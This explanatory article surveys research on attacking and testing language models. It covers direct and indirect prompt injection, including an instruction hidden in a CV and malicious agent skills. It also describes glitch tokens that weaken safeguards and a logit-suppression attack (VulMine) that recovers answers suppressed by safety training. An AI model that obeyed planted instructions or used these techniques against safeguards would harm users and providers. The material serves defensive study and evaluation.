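HouYi is a direct prompt injection because the attacker types the hostile text into the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants it in something the application reads, such as the recipe pages on other websites in the cooking example. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV for a recruiter's model to approve it. Liu and colleagues knew of indirect injections but excluded them from their study.

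| Attack | Attacker | How the text gets in | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HouYi | A user of the application | The user's own input | Mainly the developer |
| Pandora | The builder of a custom GPT | Files the builder uploads | Anyone hurt by misuse of the answers |
| Indirect injection | An outsider | A web page, email or document | The application's user or owner |

Indirect injection matters most for agents, systems that let a model take actions such as sending emails or running code. If an agent follows instructions hidden in a stranger's email, the stranger can in effect use the agent's tools. David C therefore advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the system can do when one does. A simple way to do this is to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is handling. An assistant reading mail from strangers would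 then have no access to sensitive tools. This is safer than trying to spot every hostile email, but it also prevents some of the uses people want such an assistant for.

Agents can also pick up hostile instructions from "skills", add-on packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) identifies these files as a significant route for prompt injection and provides a benchmark of how susceptible widely used agents are. Yi Liu, Gelei Deng and Yuekang Li, who co-wrote the HouYi paper, later co-wrote *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large study of security flaws in skills, and *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which examines deliberately harmful ones. Kailong Wang is not an author of either paper; the Wang cited for the first is Weizhe Wang.

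In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that existing benchmarks for web-browsing agents focus too much on whether an injection is technically possible, and they organise their own benchmark around the people an injection affects. The same criticism applies to HouYi's headline figure, which counts an application that adds a harmless phrase to its answer the same as one that reveals its developer's instructions.

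Kailong Wang's later work on applications is mostly about reliability. He is the last author of MeTMaP (2024), a method for finding cases where a RAG system wrongly matches one piece of text with another, and of OmniBench-RAG (2025), a platform for evaluating RAG tools in different subject areas. He also co-wrote a 2025 position paper arguing that trustworthy agents will need formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets its specification. In 2026 he published work on training models to choose and call software functions in a way that people can interpret.

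## Faults inside the model: glitch tokens, suppressed answers and false statements

Wang has also helped look for faults in the models themselves, mostly in open models that the researchers could run on their own machines. These studies found words that models can't process, forbidden answers that models can still produce after safety training, and false statements about ordinary facts.

Of these problems, only the suppressed answers involve a safeguard. A model that garbles a harmless word or gets a date wrong is unreliable, but these errors don't violate its provider's rules, and training it to refuse more harmful requests wouldn't fix them.

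### Where glitch tokens come from

Before training a model, developers normally build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with very short units and repeatedly joins pairs that often occur together in a sample of text. During training, the model learns an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token.

A glitch token is one that a model can't handle correctly even in simple tasks. Such tokens can arise when a string is common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model. The model then has few examples to learn from, so the token's embedding may carry almost no meaning. This is the usual explanation for "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a famous glitch token.

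Other glitch tokens are by-products of the joining process. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rastructure", which is in the vocabulary of the open model Qwen3.8 as a step towards "Infrastructure". The tokenizer normally forms the longer token, so the shorter one probably appeared rarely in the model's training.

A glitch token can make a model give an unrelated answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome and got a sensible answer. When they removed a space, so that the question contained the single token "TheNitrome", the model responded with text about curry.

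### Repeat, spell and count

Li and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of seven models: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. Each model had to repeat the token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and count its characters.

A token's glitch score is minus the number of tasks, out of three, that the model gets right. The score is -3 if the model passes all three, -2 if it fails one, and 0 if it fails all three. The team treated any token scoring -2 or higher as a glitch token, so a single failure was enough.

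The researchers found 7,895 glitch tokens among 182,517, or 4.3%. The total counts each of three vocabularies once, although several of the models share one. Models with the same vocabulary had only some of their glitch tokens in common. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared 1,827, an overlap of 65%, while the two Llama 2 models overlapped by only 34%.

Three authors sorted the tokens by hand into five types.

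| Type of token | Example | Share in GPT-4 | Share in Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words run together | ByPrimaryKey | 2.9% | 20.0% |
| Letters that form no word | davidjl | 6.3% | 27.4% |
| Symbols only | ]!= | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Letters mixed with symbols | \GeneratedValue | 34.8% | 1.9% |
| Text with accented or other non-ASCII characters | réalis | 8.4% | 45.6% |

They also sorted the models' wrong answers into five symptoms. A model might misspell the token, produce random characters, repeat the question, give an unrelated answer or say that it couldn't do the task. Random characters made up 72% of GPT-4's failures to repeat a token. In one case, a string of punctuation led text-davinci-003 to insult the user.

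In one example of a model saying it couldn't do the task, GPT-4 declined to repeat an offensive word. That is a safeguard working, and the paper's definition excludes safety objections. Such answers made up less than 3% of GPT-4's failures on any task, so they hardly affect the count.

The strictness of the test matters more, because a model processes tokens rather than letters and may use a word correctly but still misspell it or miscount its characters. The team's examples of glitch tokens include "hierarchy" and "Assuming", both ordinary words. Glitch tokens also made up more than 2% of the text in three datasets of instructions and conversations, which is a lot if they are mainly strings that rarely appear in training data. The list probably mixes tokens that the models never learned with familiar ones that they use well but can't spell.

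Testing a whole vocabulary takes hours. The team's tool, GlitchHunter, shortens the search by using the fact that glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into clusters and tests 5% of the tokens in each. It drops the clusters where it finds no glitch tokens, regroups the remaining tokens and repeats the process until there are no more clusters to drop.

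On eight open models, GlitchHunter averaged 99.44% precision (the share of flagged tokens that were glitch tokens) and 63.20% recall (the share of all glitch tokens that it found). The paper's introduction gives precision as "up to 99.44%", but that is the average, and precision was 100% on seven models. Such high precision is surprising because the published algorithm flags whole clusters after testing only samples from them. The tool may test the remaining tokens individually at the end, but the published steps don't include this.

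The times for the eight models average about 83 minutes, compared with six hours for testing every token. (The paper gives an average of 73 minutes, which doesn't match its figures.) A developer needs to run this check only once per model version, so saving five hours doesn't seem worth missing more than a third of the faults.

### GlitchProber: detection and repair

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined how models process glitch tokens. A model passes its input through a series of layers, each with attention values that set how much one token draws on the others and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each token separately. Glitch tokens produced unusual values in both the attention and the MLP, and in Llama 2 7B the differences were greatest in the later layers.

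GlitchProber uses these differences to find glitch tokens. It first takes a random 10% of the vocabulary and asks the model to repeat each token, which divides the sample into normal tokens and glitch tokens. Meanwhile, it records attention and MLP values from selected layers. It then reduces these values to 75 numbers per token using principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many measurements in a few.

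A classifier is trained on these numbers to tell the two groups apart, then is applied to the rest of the vocabulary. Finally, GlitchProber prompts the model to repeat each flagged token and drops those it repeats correctly. This guarantees 100% precision, since the researchers used the same repetition test to define a glitch token.

Zhang and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.86 on five open models. F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1. The 0.86 comes from a separate test of the tool's components, while their main comparison gives an average of only 0.78, with 64.47% recall. A larger initial sample might explain the difference, because increasing the sample from 10% to 30% of the vocabulary improved the score on Llama 2 from 0.82 to 0.85.

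GlitchProber can also correct the abnormal values. It looks for MLP units that are active for more than 99% of normal tokens and for units that normal tokens never activate. When the model processes a glitch token, GlitchProber boosts the units that should be active, damps those that should be inactive, and lets the model continue. It doesn't change the attention values, because that could disturb the connections between tokens.

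This method repaired 50.06% of glitch tokens on average, ranging from 37.60% on Mistral 7B to 62.58% on Llama 2 7B. A simpler version that made the same fixed adjustments to every model repaired 36.79%. The paper describes the corrected Llama 2 as comparable in ability to the original, but its score on a coding test fell by about a fifth, from 12.9% to 10.3%. Retraining the model to repeat tokens did far more damage, reducing the score to 0.9%.

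### How many glitch tokens are there?

Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 glitch tokens in Llama 2 7B, a fifth of its vocabulary. In the GlitchHunter study, the tool found an average of 1,494 in the same model, or 65.03% of the total, which implies a total of about 2,300.

Zhang and colleagues found more glitch tokens than the earlier study, though their method should have found fewer. They used only a repetition task, while the earlier study flagged a token if the model failed any of three tasks. At least 4,100 tokens must have passed all three tasks in the earlier study and failed the repetition task in theirs.

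The wording of the prompts is the most likely cause. The GlitchHunter team showed the model worked examples and supplied the opening words of its answer, while the GlitchProber team only asked it to repeat the token. A chat model might respond to such an odd request with a comment or correction, which the test would count as a failure.

This also makes the tools' recall hard to compare across papers. When Zhang and colleagues ran GlitchHunter on Llama 2 7B, it found 1,955 glitch tokens, more than in the original study, but its recall fell from 65% to 30% because the total number of glitch tokens had grown so much.

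Tang and colleagues measured how the definition of a glitch token changes the count in ten open models, several of them from 2026. In total, 265,098 tokens failed at least one of the three tasks, but only 146,079 failed repetition. More than a fifth failed only the counting task. Under the broadest definition, between 12% and 20% of each model's vocabulary was faulty. Llama 3.1 8B had 22,026 glitch tokens and the 70B version, which has the same vocabulary, had 15,878, so a larger model seems to have fewer.

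Whatever their true number, tokens labelled as glitch tokens often cause failures in more realistic tasks too. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 of them for each of five models and gave the models three such tasks: answering a question about a named thing, copying text exactly and completing a name in computer code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens.

The same team found that GlitchProber repaired only 24.63% of glitch tokens on its ten models, half the rate in the original study. The rate was 22.9% when they counted only failures of repetition, so the broader definition doesn't explain the drop. Some of the drop may come from newer models, and some from how a rival team set up the tool. The closest comparison is Mistral 7B, where GlitchProber repaired 37.6% on version 0.1 in the original study and 21.0% on version 0.2 in the later one.

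GlitchPatch, the team's tool, changes the model's input rather than the model itself. For each glitch token, it searches in advance for a series of normal tokens that spell the same text and that the model handles well, then substitutes that series whenever the glitch token appears. This repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens. It can't damage the model's handling of normal tokens, because it never replaces them. A cruder method, deleting the rules that create glitch tokens, repaired about 40% but broke so many longer words, including "Infrastructure", that the total number of glitch tokens rose.

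*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a newer detection method, GlitchMiner, which searches for tokens that leave a model especially uncertain about its next word. The fault persists, and Tang and colleagues cite forum posts reporting glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

Glitch tokens can also weaken safeguards. When Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. GlitchPatch reduced this to 6.1%, which suggests that the unreadable tokens caused most of the failures.

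### Answers that safety training suppresses

At each step of an answer, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The program running the model converts these scores into probabilities and picks the next token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncovering Logit Suppression Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety Alignment* that safety training lowers the scores of harmful answers without removing those answers from the model. Someone who controls the scores can therefore recover those answers. The team's tool for doing this, VulMine, was originally called JailMine.

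The attack succeeded about 95% of the time on five open models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, and took 86% less time than similar existing attacks. Its average success rate against existing defences was as high as 77%. It did much better than older attacks on the two Llama 2 models, but one older method matched it on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.

An ordinary chatbot user can't do this, because the company runs the model and controls how it picks tokens. The attack is mainly open to people who download a model and run it themselves, although some commercial services have also given developers access to scores. People with their own copy could retrain it to be less safe anyway, so the attack's main contribution is to show how little it takes to turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Li and colleagues also warn that an attacker could tamper with an open model's scoring and republish it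 as an improvement, and that developers might then build products on it without knowing about the tampering.

Refusal is a weak defence here because the attacker can make it unlikely. In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to answer a safe question on the same subject. A model asked how to steal from a museum, for example, would explain how museums protect their collections.

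They tested this defence against a related attack, but not against VulMine itself. The attack's success rate fell from 89% to 9% on Llama 3.2 3B, from 95% to 13% on Mistral 7B and from 93% to 35% on Llama 2 7B. Scores on four small tests of general ability changed little. The Llama 2 result is still poor for a defence, but it is better than the 59% the team measured for an earlier method, which trains a model to return to a refusal after it has begun a harmful answer. Neither method can protect a model from someone who undoes the training.

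### Drowzee: checking facts with logic

A model can also give a fluent, confident answer that is false, which researchers call a hallucination. Testing for hallucinations usually requires people to write questions and check the answers, and the answers go out of date. *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) automated much of this work.

Drowzee starts with 1,647,206 facts about 54,483 people, places and other things, which the team collected from Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata. Each fact consists of two items and the relation between them. Drowzee then applies logical rules to produce new facts. For example, if one writer influenced another, the second was influenced by the first, and if a town is in a region and the region is in a country, the town is in that country. Other rules cover negation and relations that hold in both directions, and Drowzee can chain several rules.

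The program turns each new fact into a yes-or-no question. Because it derived the fact by logic, it already has the correct answer. It can also reverse the meaning of a question, which must change the correct answer from yes to no. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which uses known relations between inputs and outputs to find errors without a person labeling every case.

Drowzee also asks the model to list the facts behind its answer, because a model can be right by accident. One question was whether the Russian general Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had served in the same war. Both served in the First World War, so Llama 2 7B was correct when it answered yes. But it also gave Karbyshev's birth year as 1960 and listed him as having fought in Chechnya, although he died in 1945.

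To check the explanation, Drowzee extracts the items and relations in it and compares them with those in the database. For items and relations separately, it divides the number that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If the result is below 0.8 for items or relations, Drowzee counts the answer as a hallucination.

The team generated 7,200 test cases in nine subject areas and tried them on six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Error rates ranged from 24.7% for GPT-4 to 59.8% for the worst model, with GPT-3.5 at 42.1%. The models did particularly badly on natural science and mathematics. About half of the errors came from faulty reasoning and about 40% from false knowledge, with some overlap. Editing the models to correct individual facts worked for fewer than 1,000 facts.

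These rates don't show how often the models make false statements in normal use, because the team designed the questions to be difficult. The scoring can also be too harsh. An explanation that contains all three expected relations and one other scores 0.75, and by the published formula it counts as a hallucination even if everything in it is true.

The authors estimate that 99.6% of the answers they flagged were real hallucinations, but this estimate comes from the 270 cases they used to choose the 0.8 threshold. A fresh sample would have been a better test.

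However, Drowzee counts "I don't know" as correct. This is reasonable in a test for false statements, but a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. The rates therefore measure how often a model misleads people, and finding out how often it helps them would require a separate test.

Wang and his colleagues extended the method in *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), adding rules for reasoning about time and increasing the number of models to nine. Error rates on the time-based questions ranged from 16.7% to 39.2%. The paper describes models as especially prone to errors about time, but this range is lower than the 24.7% to 59.8% it reports for other questions.

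One of their examples shows why supplying a model with better facts wouldn't be enough. They asked Claude 3.5 whether the television series *Ben 10* had aired between one and three years after 2000. The model correctly stated that the series ran from 2005 to 2008, then concluded that this fell between 2001 and 2003.
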